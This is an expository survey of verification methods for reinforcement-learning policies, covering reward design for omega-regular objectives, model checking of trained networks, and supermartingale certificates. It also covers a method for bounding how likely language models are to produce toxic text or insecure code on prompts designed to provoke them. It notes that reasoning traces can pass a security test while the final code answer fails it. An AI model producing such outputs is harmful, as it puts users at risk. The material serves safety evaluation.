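Giving the same reward for every accepting transition can still favour the wrong policy. Hahn and colleagues compare two policies. The first is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps, so it meets the requirement with probability 1 and has an average reward of 0.1. Under the second, there is a 0.5 probability that every transition is accepting and a 0.5 probability that none is, so it meets the requirement with probability 0.5 but has a higher average reward of 0.5.

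Their solution adds a final state to the product. After each accepting transition, the run moves to this state with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1. The agent maximises the probability of reaching it. A path with N accepting transitions reaches the final state with probability 1 − ζᴺ. That probability is 1 if N is infinite, however rare the accepting transitions are, and close to 0 if N is small.

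A run can take a long time to reach the final state, needing 10,000 accepting transitions on average when ζ = 0.9999. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) therefore give rewards earlier and show that this is equivalent to a discounted return with a biased discount. If each accepting transition gives a reward of 1 − ζ, and the discount ζ applies only after such transitions, the return on a path with N accepting transitions is again 1 − ζᴺ.

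This return overstates the probability of meeting the requirement, because accepting transitions also earn rewards on paths where they eventually stop. Let a be the true probability for a deterministic memoryless policy on the product, and f the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters a bottom component. The expected return p(ζ) then satisfies

a ≤ p(ζ) ≤ a + (1 − ζ) · f

Let δ be the difference between the highest value of a and the next highest among these policies. If (1 − ζ) · f is below δ for every policy, any policy that maximises the return also maximises the probability of the event.

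As an example where this condition fails, suppose one policy takes 20 accepting transitions and then none, so it never meets the requirement. Another meets the requirement with probability 0.75 and takes no accepting transitions on the paths that violate it. Their expected returns are 1 − ζ²⁰ and 0.75. At ζ = 0.9 the first return is 0.88, so maximizing the expected return selects the first policy over the second. The second policy has the higher return only when ζ is above about 0.933.

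Both f and δ depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. Alur and colleagues call this the method's main drawback and note that people simply choose a large default value. But if some policy meets the requirement with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 is correct in principle, because only policies that do so have a return of exactly 1.

Even then, numerical errors can matter. Hahn and colleagues tested a 41-state model with two choices. One leads through a series of accepting transitions to a dead end, while the other leads, without any accepting transitions along the way, to a component where they recur forever. For small ζ, the learner couldn't distinguish the two returns, so it chose at random and met the requirement with probability 0.5, but for larger ζ it found the right choice. Across 21 test models, the learned probabilities agreed with a model checker's,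 but in 19 of those models the requirement could be met with probability 1.

Another common scheme, by Bozkurt and colleagues, also discounts the steps between accepting transitions, by a factor even closer to 1. Its guarantee likewise holds only above an unknown threshold. Setting that second factor to exactly 1 removes the penalty for slow progress, but then the first-step equations can have many solutions. In a component without accepting transitions, the equations only require all values to be equal, the same problem as with the failure state. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) studies conditions that rule out the false solutions, and *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) studies when repeated updates converge to the right one.

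### Average rewards

Delay doesn't lower a long-run average reward, so using one avoids the discount threshold. For reachability, Alur and colleagues use a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 at every step once the run has reached the target. The average reward then equals the probability of reaching the target, whatever the transition probabilities are. The same method works for safety, with a reward of 1 at every step until the first violation.

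"Visit B infinitely often" is harder, because a long-run average depends on how frequent the visits are. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine whose only input is whether the current state is in B works for every MDP. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives a simpler example where rewards without memory fail: a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A path with one visit has the same long-run average as a path with none, so no reward on single transitions can make one visit optimal and exclude zero. A reward machine that counts visits solves this by giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is one.

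The same paper proves that, for given sets of states and actions, every omega-regular event has a reward machine that works. Suppose first that we know which transitions are possible. For each state of the product from which the agent can keep satisfying the requirement, the machine has one fixed plan for doing so, which assigns one action to each state. The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step while the agent follows this plan and nothing after the agent deviates. An agent whose plan has an accepting transition every ten steps therefore receives as much reward as an agent whose plan has one at every step.

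If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine also stores all those seen so far and updates its plans, which makes it exponentially large. In both cases a policy's average reward never exceeds its probability of meeting the requirement, and the highest achievable average reward equals the highest achievable probability. A policy within 0.01 of the best average reward is therefore within 0.01 of the best probability. Alur and colleagues prove that discounted rewards can't provide this guarantee for safety if each step of the modified model uses at most one step of the original. The probability of staying safe forever can drop from 1 to 0 when a loop's probability falls from 1 to 0.999999, while a discounted return hardly changes.

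The paper also shows that a learner can approach the optimum by solving discounted problems with discount factors closer and closer to 1, though without any bound on how long this takes.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn in a single endless run, without resets. It assumes the agent can reach any state from any other, and it considers requirements that no finite beginning of a run can violate, such as "succeed infinitely often". The running example doesn't meet this assumption, because failure is final. The version with restarts does, and in that version "always safe" and "always risk" both succeed infinitely often with probability 1.

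In such models the best probability is always 0 or 1, so many policies often tie for it. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a second objective, an ordinary average reward, which the agent maximises among the policies most likely to meet the requirement. Pairing the MDP with an automaton can create states the agent can't return from, so they construct reward machines that avoid this. In their experiments, the method reliably found optimal policies without resets, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

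### What no reward can express

With enough memory, rewards can express far more than preferences between single steps. Finite memory is enough for all omega-regular events. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) goes beyond finite automata by using monitors that can store numbers and text, and it mentions other reward machines with a stack. If the state includes the cost so far, "the total cost exceeds 20" is also a reachability event.

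All these rewards have an expectation that is linear in the path measure, even when they depend on the whole path, and this limits which policies they can single out. The engineer in the earlier example set one bound on success and another on taking the risk, and only randomised policies meet both. Suppose one of these policies maximises E[R] for some function R of the whole path. That policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, and its expected value is the weighted average of theirs. Almost all of them must then have the same maximal value, so a learner that maximises E[R] could return one of them, which would break a bound. Therefore, no such reward can make the policies that meet both bounds the only optimal ones.

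The variance of the return poses a similar difficulty, because each path's contribution depends on the average over all the others. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive exact conditions under which a single reward on states and actions can express a task with several objectives, a task with an attitude to risk, or a modal task. Modal tasks, such as always remaining able to return to the start, concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate find that a single reward of this kind can't express most of the tasks in each class.

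## How is a trained agent checked against a probability bound?

Training produces a policy, usually a neural network. To check whether an agent for the running example meets the bound P≥0.7[F success], we need the probability of success in the Markov chain that its policy induces. We no longer need to consider other policies, because the agent will run only this one.

### One decision or a whole run

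*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise verification, which checks a single decision, from multi-step verification. In step-wise verification, the user specifies a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and a solver determines whether the network maps any input in X to an output in Y. In the survey's example, a robot with an obstacle directly ahead can go forward, left or right. X contains the sensor readings for this situation and all readings within a small margin of them, and the unsafe output is "forward". If no reading in X makes the network choose "forward", sensor noise of that size can't make the robot drive into the obstacle at that moment.

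Some solvers search for a violating input, which is an NP-hard problem. Others compute bounds on the network's outputs, which is faster but can be inconclusive. Neither method uses the environment's transition probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on how often the robot meets an obstacle or what happens after it turns left.

In the running example, a network that chooses the safe action in s1 under every small change to its input passes a step-wise check that it never takes the risk. But it follows the "always safe" policy, which still fails with probability 0.25. Small errors can also build up. If noise can turn a robot by 0.1 degrees at each step and nothing corrects this, the robot may be 10 degrees off course after 100 steps, even though each decision was within tolerance. A network can also fail a step-wise check at an input that never occurs in a run.

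Multi-step verification analyses the policy and the environment together, which is necessary for checking a bound on an outcome. It is less developed. Only three of the methods Marzari and colleagues compare in their overview work with whole runs, and there are no standard benchmarks for such methods.

### Building the chain from the network

COOL-MC is an open-source tool for multi-step verification that connects trained policies to the model checker Storm. The user supplies an MDP, a policy and a PCTL bound. The MDP is written in the PRISM language, which uses variables for the state and a command for each action. If the variable s is 0 in s0, 1 in s1, 2 after success and 3 after failure, the command for "safe" is

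[safe] s=1 → 0.3:(s′=2) + 0.1:(s′=3) + 0.6:(s′=0)

The condition before the arrow determines where the action is available. The terms after it give the probability of each new value of s.

The tool then builds the induced chain as follows:

1. Put the starting state on a list.
2. Take a state from the list, convert it to the network's input, and read the chosen action from the output.
3. Add a transition to every state to which this action can lead, with the probability from the MDP. Put any new states on the list.
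4. Repeat the second and third steps until the list is empty. States in which the event is already decided need no successors.

Storm solves the first-step equations for this chain and compares the result with the bound. Suppose that in s1 the network's output is 2.1 for "safe" and 1.7 for "risk". The chain then contains the transitions of "safe" and none of those of "risk", the probability of success is 0.75, and the agent meets the bound of 0.7. (The earlier cautions about rounding and stopping rules apply here too.)

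The tool queries the network once per reachable state and doesn't examine its internals, so a larger network only makes each query slower. The number of reachable states limits which problems the tool can check.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the procedure to a blood bank that orders platelets, which expire within five days. The state records the day of the week, the stock at each age, the pending order, and whether the next step is an order or a day's random demand. A network with three layers of 256 neurons chooses how much to order. Gross trained it to minimise a penalty in which each missing unit counts five times as much as an expired one.

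The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, but the chain for stockouts under the trained policy has only 5,209. The probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps, or 100 days at two steps per day, is 2.9%, so the policy meets a bound of 5%. If the risk stayed the same, the probability of a stockout within a year would be about 10%.

Storm can also analyse the full MDP in this case, and it finds that the lowest stockout probability any policy can achieve is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The network's stockout probability is far higher, though a policy chosen only to minimise stockouts might let many more platelets expire.

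We can use the same chain to check other properties of the policy. Gross uses an until formula to find the probability that the stock runs out without first falling below five units. This probability is 1.5%, so about half of the stockouts would happen without a period of low stock to warn the staff.

### Which policy does the check cover?

The result applies to the deployed agent only if the tool chooses actions the same way the agent does. Many networks output a probability for each action, and the agent can either take the most probable action or sample from the distribution. Suppose a network gives "safe" a probability of 0.6 in s1. Taking the most probable action produces the "always safe" policy, which succeeds with probability 0.75. Sampling produces the 60/40 policy, which succeeds with probability 0.594 and falls below the bound of 0.7.

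Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, built both chains for the same trained networks. In a version of the game Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, the probability of ever colliding was 0 when the agent always took its top action and 1 when it sampled its actions. Even a small constant chance of collision at each step can raise the probability to 1, because the event has no deadline. In two other games, the two methods gave the same results. The Crazy Climber chain had 8,192 states with the top action and 40,960 with sampling, as many as the full MDP.

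A network may also choose an action that is unavailable in the current state. COOL-MC then takes the first available action in alphabetical order (Gross, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*). Suppose the network's top action in s1 is "go", which is available only in s0. The tool replaces it with "risk", and the system succeeds with probability 0.5. If the modeller had named the "risk" action "take risk", the tool would have chosen "safe" instead, and the probability would have been 0.75 for the same network. A deployed agent might instead stop or query the network again, in which case neither probability would apply.

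Random errors inside the agent are part of its policy too. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) studies policies that run on quantum circuits, where hardware noise changes the action probabilities. Without noise, the quantum policy reached the goal in a small skiing task with probability 0.437, compared with 0.45 for a conventional policy. Most kinds of noise made the quantum policies worse, but a low level of one kind raised the probability in the skiing task to 27% above the conventional policy's.

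Hidden memory causes a more basic problem. A recurrent neural network passes a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next, so it can act differently on a second visit to the same state. If such a network plays "safe once, then risk", a tool that queries it only once in s1, with fresh memory, records "safe" and reports a success probability of 0.75 when the true value is 0.6.

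In principle, we can include the hidden state in the chain, as we did with the modes of a finite-memory policy. But almost every history may produce a different hidden state, so the chain can grow into the full tree of histories. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) consider the narrower problem of computing, for a given observation, the size of the set of possible hidden states that lead to an unsafe action. They prove that even this is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

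They therefore estimate the answer. They train a classifier on hidden states from the policy's own runs to recognise which hidden states can occur, then sample to estimate how many of these lead to the unsafe action. The user chooses the allowed error and the confidence level. The result still concerns a single decision, and they measure hidden states by volume, so a large region that the policy rarely enters counts for more than a small one it enters often.

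The model may also omit features that the agent would observe when deployed. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) examines a policy that chooses doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The MDP comes from about 17,000 intensive-care records and groups patients' conditions into 716 states. Over all policies, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751, and the trained network achieves the maximum.

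The network takes 47 measurements as its input. For each state, COOL-MC supplies the measurements at the centre of that group, so the check covers the network's decisions at no more than 716 points. Real patients fall between these points, where the network may choose differently. Gross found that in 93.4% of the states the most influential input was the dose of fluids over the previous four hours. The network may therefore have learned to adjust the last dose without paying much attention to the patient's condition. This doesn't lower its survival probability in the model, but it could matter for patients whose measurements differ from those at the centres. (Whether the transition probabilities are right for today's patients is a separate question.)

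### Language models as policies

For a language model, the tool turns each state into a prompt and reads an action from the answer. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* reports results for five small open models and for networks trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the probability of a bad outcome in three tasks.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into water | Trader goes bankrupt |
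|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

In the second task, Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a slippery four-by-four grid with four holes. Mistral never reaches the goal, because its chain has only four states and the shortest route passes through seven cells. It appears to do better than the trained network because it never falls into a hole. A bound on the probability of reaching the goal would have revealed that failure.

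DeepSeek's result of 0 for the taxi depends partly on the default action that replaces faulty answers. The chain has six states, and two of DeepSeek's answers were faulty. Queries to a language model can also be slow. Building DeepSeek's chain for Frozen Lake took more than four hours, although the chain has only 17 states.

In *Weight-Space Programming*, Gross used two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, in a different way. The language model reads the PRISM code and the requirement, then writes all the weights of a small neural network, which becomes the policy. This is possible because neurons can represent simple rules exactly. If f is a whole number, then

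max(0, f − 3) − max(0, f − 4)

is 1 when f is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. Two neurons can therefore detect whether a taxi has at least four units of fuel.

Gross ran each language model three times on each of three tasks. All 18 networks achieved the highest possible probability before the language model received any optimal actions or results from Storm. That probability was 0.822 for reaching the goal on Frozen Lake and 1 on the other two tasks.

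One of these tasks was to complete two taxi jobs. Gross then checked the same six taxi networks, unchanged, on three jobs. Four completed all three with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. Those two went wrong only after the second job. The original check couldn't detect this, because the event "complete two jobs" had already happened by then.

### Why accurate actions don't guarantee the outcome

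Gross also measured each network's accuracy, the share of states in which its top action is optimal. An action is optimal if taking it and then acting optimally still gives the highest possible probability. Two of the taxi networks had an accuracy of only 39% but completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome.

The reverse happened with a stricter requirement:

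P≥1[¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U two jobs done]

The taxi must complete both jobs, and until then it must never have less than four units of fuel while carrying a passenger. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although its accuracy was 37.9%. The language model then received a list of states in which the network's action was not optimal and edited the network's weights. This raised the accuracy to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. After one round of feedback from Storm, the language model produced a network that again met the requirement with probability 1.

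The model for this task has 6,880 states, so an accuracy of 98.4% leaves up to about 110 states with a wrong action. A single one is enough to ruin the outcome if every run passes through it. More generally, suppose that two deterministic memoryless policies π and σ differ only on a set D of states. Their runs can stay identical until they enter D, so by the coupling argument, for any event E,

|Pr^π(E) − Pr^σ(E)| ≤ Pr^π(the run ever visits D)

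This bound depends on how likely a run is to visit the states in D, while accuracy depends on how many states D contains. The probability of visiting D can be 1 even if D contains a single state, or 0 even if it contains half of all the states.

The left side can also be small when visits to D are common. In the platelet study, Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6. This changed the action in 11.8% of the reachable states, but the probability of a stockout fell only from 2.9% to 2.87%.

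Even 100% accuracy does not ensure that a policy ever succeeds. In the running example with the added action "wait", a policy that always waits in s0 and plays safe in s1 chooses an optimal action in every state but never succeeds.

Counting disagreements along actual runs is more useful because it gives more weight to the states that runs visit often. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, do this for teams of five to seven drones. They replace each drone's neural network with a decision tree, which a model checker can analyse more easily. On recorded states that they had not used to build the trees, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time.

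If two policies disagree at an average fraction d of the steps, the probability that they disagree at least once in T steps is at most T · d. For one drone over 200 steps, this bound is 200 · 0.021 = 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. For the bound to guarantee that every outcome's probability under the tree is within one percentage point of its probability under the network, the two would have to agree at 99.995% of the steps.

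The model checker analysed only the trees, so Farooq and Iqbal also simulated the original networks. The model checker calculated a collision probability of 0.3% for the trees, against a limit of 1%, and the safety results from simulation differed from the model checker's by less than 0.6 percentage points. The evidence that the networks themselves stay below the limit comes from these simulations.

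### Exact calculation and simulation

We can estimate a probability by simulating the agent many times and counting how often the event occurs. This doesn't require a list of states, and it works for agents with hidden memory. The estimate is often precise enough to check a bound. With 1,000 simulated runs of the platelet policy, the 95% confidence interval for the stockout probability would typically be about 1.9% to 3.9%, which is below the 5% bound.

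Rare failures are much harder to find. If an agent fails in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of showing no failures. After 1,000 runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000, we need about 30,000 runs without a failure, and for one in a billion we need about three billion. Marzari and colleagues list rare events over long runs as an open problem in the field.

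An exact calculation avoids this difficulty. For a deadline of 200 steps, Storm can apply the one-step operator 200 times, whether the answer is 0.5 or 10⁻¹⁰. Storm can also handle events without a deadline, but a simulation has to stop at some point, and a run that has not failed by then might still fail later.

In the platelet study, for example, Gross calculated the expected number of steps before the trained policy first places an order of each size. Some sizes never occur. An order of 19 units does occur, but only after about 400 million steps on average, which is more than half a million years of daily operation. In any practical simulation, that order would look the same as the ones that never occur.

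## What can be proved when there are too many states to list?

COOL-MC can only check systems whose reachable states it can list. Listing them is impossible for a robot whose position is a real number, or for a queue with no maximum length. It is infeasible for a language model whose state is the whole text so far, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. We can still bound the probability of an outcome in such systems by grouping similar states, finding a suitable function on the states, or exploring only the most likely paths.

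### Grouping states into regions

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) verifies networks that control a pendulum or balance a pole on a cart. The network picks one action in each state, but faulty hardware may skip the action or carry it out twice. The aim is to determine how likely the system is to fail within k steps. From a single starting position, the system can reach only finitely many states in k steps, because each step has finitely many possible results. But the system can start anywhere in a range, and each starting position gives a different chain.

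Bacci and Parker therefore build a finite MDP whose states are boxes of positions:

1. Cover the possible starting positions with boxes.
2. Split each box into parts on which the network picks the same action.
3. For each part and each possible fault, compute a box that contains every position the system could move to.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for the new boxes, up to k steps from the start.

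The actual position lies in one part of its box, but the box doesn't determine which part, so the MDP treats the part as a choice. The maximum probability of failure over all choices is an upper bound on the probability of failure from every position in the box, provided that a box counts as failed when any position in it is a failure. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. The part that contains the actual position is one of the available choices, and the next box contains the actual next position, for which the bound already holds.

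*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the method to networks that choose actions at random. The action probabilities vary within a region, so the method computes a lower and an upper bound for each. The result is an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities.

Suppose the system in the running example also has a temperature, and its network plays safe with a probability that depends on the temperature but stays between 0.6 and 0.8. We can group all temperatures together and use only this range. Playing safe more often makes success more likely here, so the two ends of the range give the bounds. However the temperature changes, the system's probability of success stays between 0.594, the value under the 60/40 policy, and 0.654.

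An interval MDP stores a separate range for each transition, so it loses information about how the probabilities vary together. From s1 the ranges are 0.36 to 0.48 for returning to s0, 0.34 to 0.38 for success and 0.18 to 0.26 for failure. These ranges allow the combination 0.44, 0.38 and 0.18, which no single probability of playing safe produces. The bounds on the probability of success therefore widen to 0.567 and 0.679.

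Smaller regions give tighter bounds. If the network chooses the safe action with probability 0.6 to 0.7 when the system is cold and 0.7 to 0.8 when it is warm, and the system is cold only on its first attempt, the original bounds narrow to 0.603 and 0.635. Bacci and Parker likewise split regions whose ranges are too wide to be useful.

Their theorem covers only the upper bound on the probability of failure. They also compute a value using the lowest probabilities in each range but the worst part of each region, and point out that this isn't necessarily a lower bound. To get a lower bound, we have to minimise over the parts as well, and count a region as failed only if every state in it is a failure.

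The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of variables. Dividing each variable into ten intervals gives 10,000 boxes for the four variables of a pole on a cart, and 10⁴⁷ for the 47 measurements in the sepsis study. Building only the boxes the system can reach reduces the number, but each step also adds positions the system can't reach. Marzari and colleagues note that in a related method this overestimate grows with the time horizon.

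More recent methods learn the regions together with a model of the environment, and estimate how much the model differs from the real system. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that current error estimates are too conservative and often assume that the agent will keep visiting the same states. In one example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has rarely been there and has not encountered the forklifts that use it.

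### Functions that bound the probability of failure

The next method needs no regions. Suppose we can find a function V on the states such that

- V is never negative,
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and
- in every other state, the average of V after one step is at most its current value.

Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of V at the initial state. For a finite chain, a vector u with B(u) ≤ u is the same kind of certificate, but V can be used even when there are infinitely many states.

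The values of V along a run form a supermartingale, a sequence of random values whose expected next value is never above the current one. (We stop the run at its first unsafe state.) In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved that if a supermartingale M₀, M₁, … is never negative and starts at m, then for every c > 0

Pr(Mₙ ≥ c for some n) ≤ m/c

To prove this for c = 1, we freeze the sequence as soon as it reaches 1. Freezing doesn't make the average rise, so the average after n steps is still at most m. Let pₙ be the probability that the sequence has reached 1 within n steps. If it has, the frozen value is at least 1, and otherwise it is at least 0, so the average is at least pₙ. Therefore pₙ ≤ m for every n. As n grows, pₙ increases to the probability of ever reaching 1, so that probability is also at most m. For any other c, we divide the sequence by c.

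As an example, consider a random walk on the integers that starts at 0, and at each step goes up by 1 with probability 0.4 and down by 1 with probability 0.6. To bound the probability of ever reaching level 10, let V(x) = (2/3)^(10−x). This is 1 at level 10, and its average after one step from x is

0.4 · (2/3)^(9−x) + 0.6 · (2/3)^(11−x) = (0.6 + 0.4) · (2/3)^(10−x) = V(x)

The walk therefore reaches level 10 with probability at most (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. In this case the bound is also the exact probability.

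All three conditions matter. The function x/10 is 1 at level 10 and falls on average, but it can be negative. If negative values were allowed, its starting value of 0 would wrongly imply that the walk never reaches level 10. If the walk has a floor at 0, where it stays put instead of going down, the average of (2/3)^(10−x) after a step from 0 is 1.2 times its current value, so the certificate fails. It must fail because this walk reaches level 10 with probability 1.

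### Events over infinite time

We can combine two functions to prove that something good happens with at least a certain probability. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) gives the example of a gambler who starts with 10 coins and in each round wins one with probability 0.51 or loses one with probability 0.49. The true probability that the gambler eventually loses everything is (49/51)¹⁰, or about 0.6703.

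One function bounds the probability that the gambler ever reaches some level y:

V₀(x) = (1 − (49/51)ˣ) / (1 − (49/51)ʸ)

The other is V₁(x) = y − x, which falls by 0.02 on average in every round. A non-negative quantity can't keep falling at that average rate forever, so with probability 1 the gambler reaches either 0 or y. The probability of ruin is therefore at least 1 − V₀(10), which is 0.62 for y = 50, 0.66 for y = 100 and 0.6702 for y = 200.

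The same division works for omega-regular events. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) introduced a certificate for these events, but it can only show that they have probability 1. In 2025, Abate and colleagues and a separate group extended such certificates to other probabilities. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) pairs the system with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. A safety function shows that the run stays in some set of states forever with probability at least p. Within that set, a liveness function must fall by a fixed amount on average in every non-accepting state, but may rise by a bounded amount in accepting states. A run that stays in the set must therefore keep returning to accepting states, since otherwise the liveness function would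 eventually fall below 0. The event therefore has probability at least p.

The safety function W may take negative values, which makes it easier to find. It must be at least 0 in the states to avoid and at most some η < 0 at the start. In each step, it must fall by at least ε > 0 on average, and its possible changes must lie in an interval of length M. With c = 8ε/M², Hoeffding's lemma shows that e^(cW) never rises on average. Since e^(cW) is positive, and at least 1 in the states to avoid, Ville's inequality shows that the probability of reaching them is at most e^(8εη/M²).

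For the walk with steps of probability 0.4 and 0.6, we can take W(x) = x − 10, with ε = 0.2, M = 2 and η = −10. The bound is then e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, slightly above the exact probability of 1.7%.

In one of Henzinger and colleagues' examples, a walk starts between 2 and 3 and moves at each step by a random amount between −2 and 1. If it passes 100, it stops there. Their certificate proves that, with probability at least 1 − e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.99995), the walk is at or below 0 infinitely often.

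Because the complement of an omega-regular event is also omega-regular, a lower bound on the complement's probability gives an upper bound on the event's probability. Abate and colleagues bound the probability that a gambler who starts with 50 coins eventually stays at 100 or more without first falling below 10. With y = 200, their certificates show that this probability is between 0.80 and 0.81.

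### Finding and checking certificates

Henzinger and colleagues search for certificates automatically. They write the functions as polynomials with unknown coefficients, turn the conditions into inequalities and pass these to a solver. On a laptop, their method proved a bound of 0.9999 for each of 11 problems, taking between 0.35 seconds and three minutes, and for five of them it also found the controller. All of these problems were random walks in one dimension with linear functions. The number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree d in n variables grows roughly as nᵈ.

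A bound can be true even if the search fails. The right function may not be a polynomial of the chosen degree, and Henzinger and colleagues note that some true statements have no certificate of the kind they use.

Abate and colleagues prove that a suitable set of states to stay in always exists, with as small an error as we like. Their theorem applies to events that don't depend on any finite beginning of the run, such as "visit B infinitely often". By a theorem of Paul Lévy, the probability of the event from the run's current state tends to 1 if the event will happen and to 0 if it won't. We can therefore take the set of states from which this probability is above a small threshold. The event happens on almost every run that stays in this set, and we can lower the threshold to leave out as few of the runs where it happens as we like. A liveness function for this set may not exist or may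 be hard to find.

When polynomials are too simple to serve as V, we can train a neural network instead. Training tests the conditions only at sampled states, so V could still rise on average somewhere between them. Marzari and colleagues point out that verifying the learned function is then a separate problem.

We can check it with a grid. Let D(s) be the average of V after one step from s, minus V(s). Suppose D is at most −0.01 at every grid point and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. If every state is within 0.001 of a grid point, then D is at most 0 everywhere. This takes 500 points for one variable between 0 and 1, and about 60 billion for four such variables if we measure distance by the largest difference in any variable. The network solvers used for step-wise verification can help because they bound the output over a whole cell and split the cell only if the bound is inconclusive.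 The calculation also needs a model of how the system moves, and Delgrange notes that many methods for learning certificates require the dynamics to be fully known and differentiable.

### Exploring the likeliest texts

A language model's next token can depend on the whole text so far, so different texts never lead to the same state, and the paths form a tree. Each token is an action with only one possible result, so the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities.

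We can bound the probability of harm by exploring only part of this tree. Suppose the explored branches hold 90% of the total probability, including 2% from harmful responses. The remaining 10% could be all harmless or all harmful, so the probability of harm is between 2% and 12%. As in interval iteration, the gap between the bounds is the probability not yet assigned to either outcome.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) always explores the most probable undecided branch next. If the branch is an unfinished text, one run of the model gives the probabilities of all its continuations. If it is a complete response, a fixed test determines whether it violates the requirement. The paper proves that no other order needs fewer runs of the model to reach every text with a probability above a given tolerance. Adding a token never makes a text more probable, so taking the most probable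 branch first extends all the unfinished texts above the tolerance before any others.

They applied the method to five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts designed to provoke harmful responses and considering responses of up to 32 tokens. They call a prompt risky if the probability of a violation is above 10%, and safe otherwise. The table shows how many of the 300 prompts per task they could classify as risky or safe using the bounds.

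| Model | Toxic text: risky | safe | open | Insecure code: risky | safe | open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 97 | 57 | 146 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 117 | 59 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 120 | 19 | 161 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 155 | 25 | 120 |

Many prompts stay open because the tolerance of 0.001 limits the probability of each undecided branch but not the total across branches. For example, 500 branches with a probability of 0.0009 each would have a total probability of 45%.

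Wadhwa and colleagues compared this tree search with a method that samples whole responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. The sampling method's bounds are also valid, but each sample requires generating a full response, and a repeated response adds nothing to the total. The tree search identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts for toxicity, with less than a quarter of the model runs. For Gemma, the average lower bound on the probability of toxic text was 68% with the tree search and 5% with sampling.

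The toxicity test helps here because a response counts as toxic if any beginning of it does. Once the search finds a toxic beginning, every response in its cylinder, meaning every response that starts that way, also counts as toxic. For insecure code, the search identified only 1.2 times as many risky prompts as sampling did. Checking a prompt took about two minutes on average.

For reasoning models, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and then bounded the probabilities of the answers that could follow it. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security test, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of failing it in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another, a risk that someone reading only the reasoning would have missed.

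### Where the dropped probability goes

To keep the tree small, these tools also drop unlikely tokens. Suppose three tokens could come next, with probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and only the last leads to harm. If we keep the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches 0.95, we drop the harmful one.

Suppose we leave out a token with probability 0.04, and none of the other tokens leads to harm. If we move the omitted token's probability to a separate "unknown" state, the other probabilities stay the same, and we correctly find that the probability of harm is between 0 and 0.04. If we instead divide the remaining probabilities by 0.96 so that they add up to 1, the probability of harm becomes 0. This gives us the path measure of a different policy, which is the right one to use if the deployed system drops tokens in the same way, as many do. Otherwise, rescaling can hide the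 harmful outcomes we are looking for.

If each step keeps at least a fraction α of the probability, then by the coupling argument, the two policies' probabilities for any event within L tokens differ by at most 1 − αᴸ. For α = 0.99 and L = 32, the bound is about 0.28.
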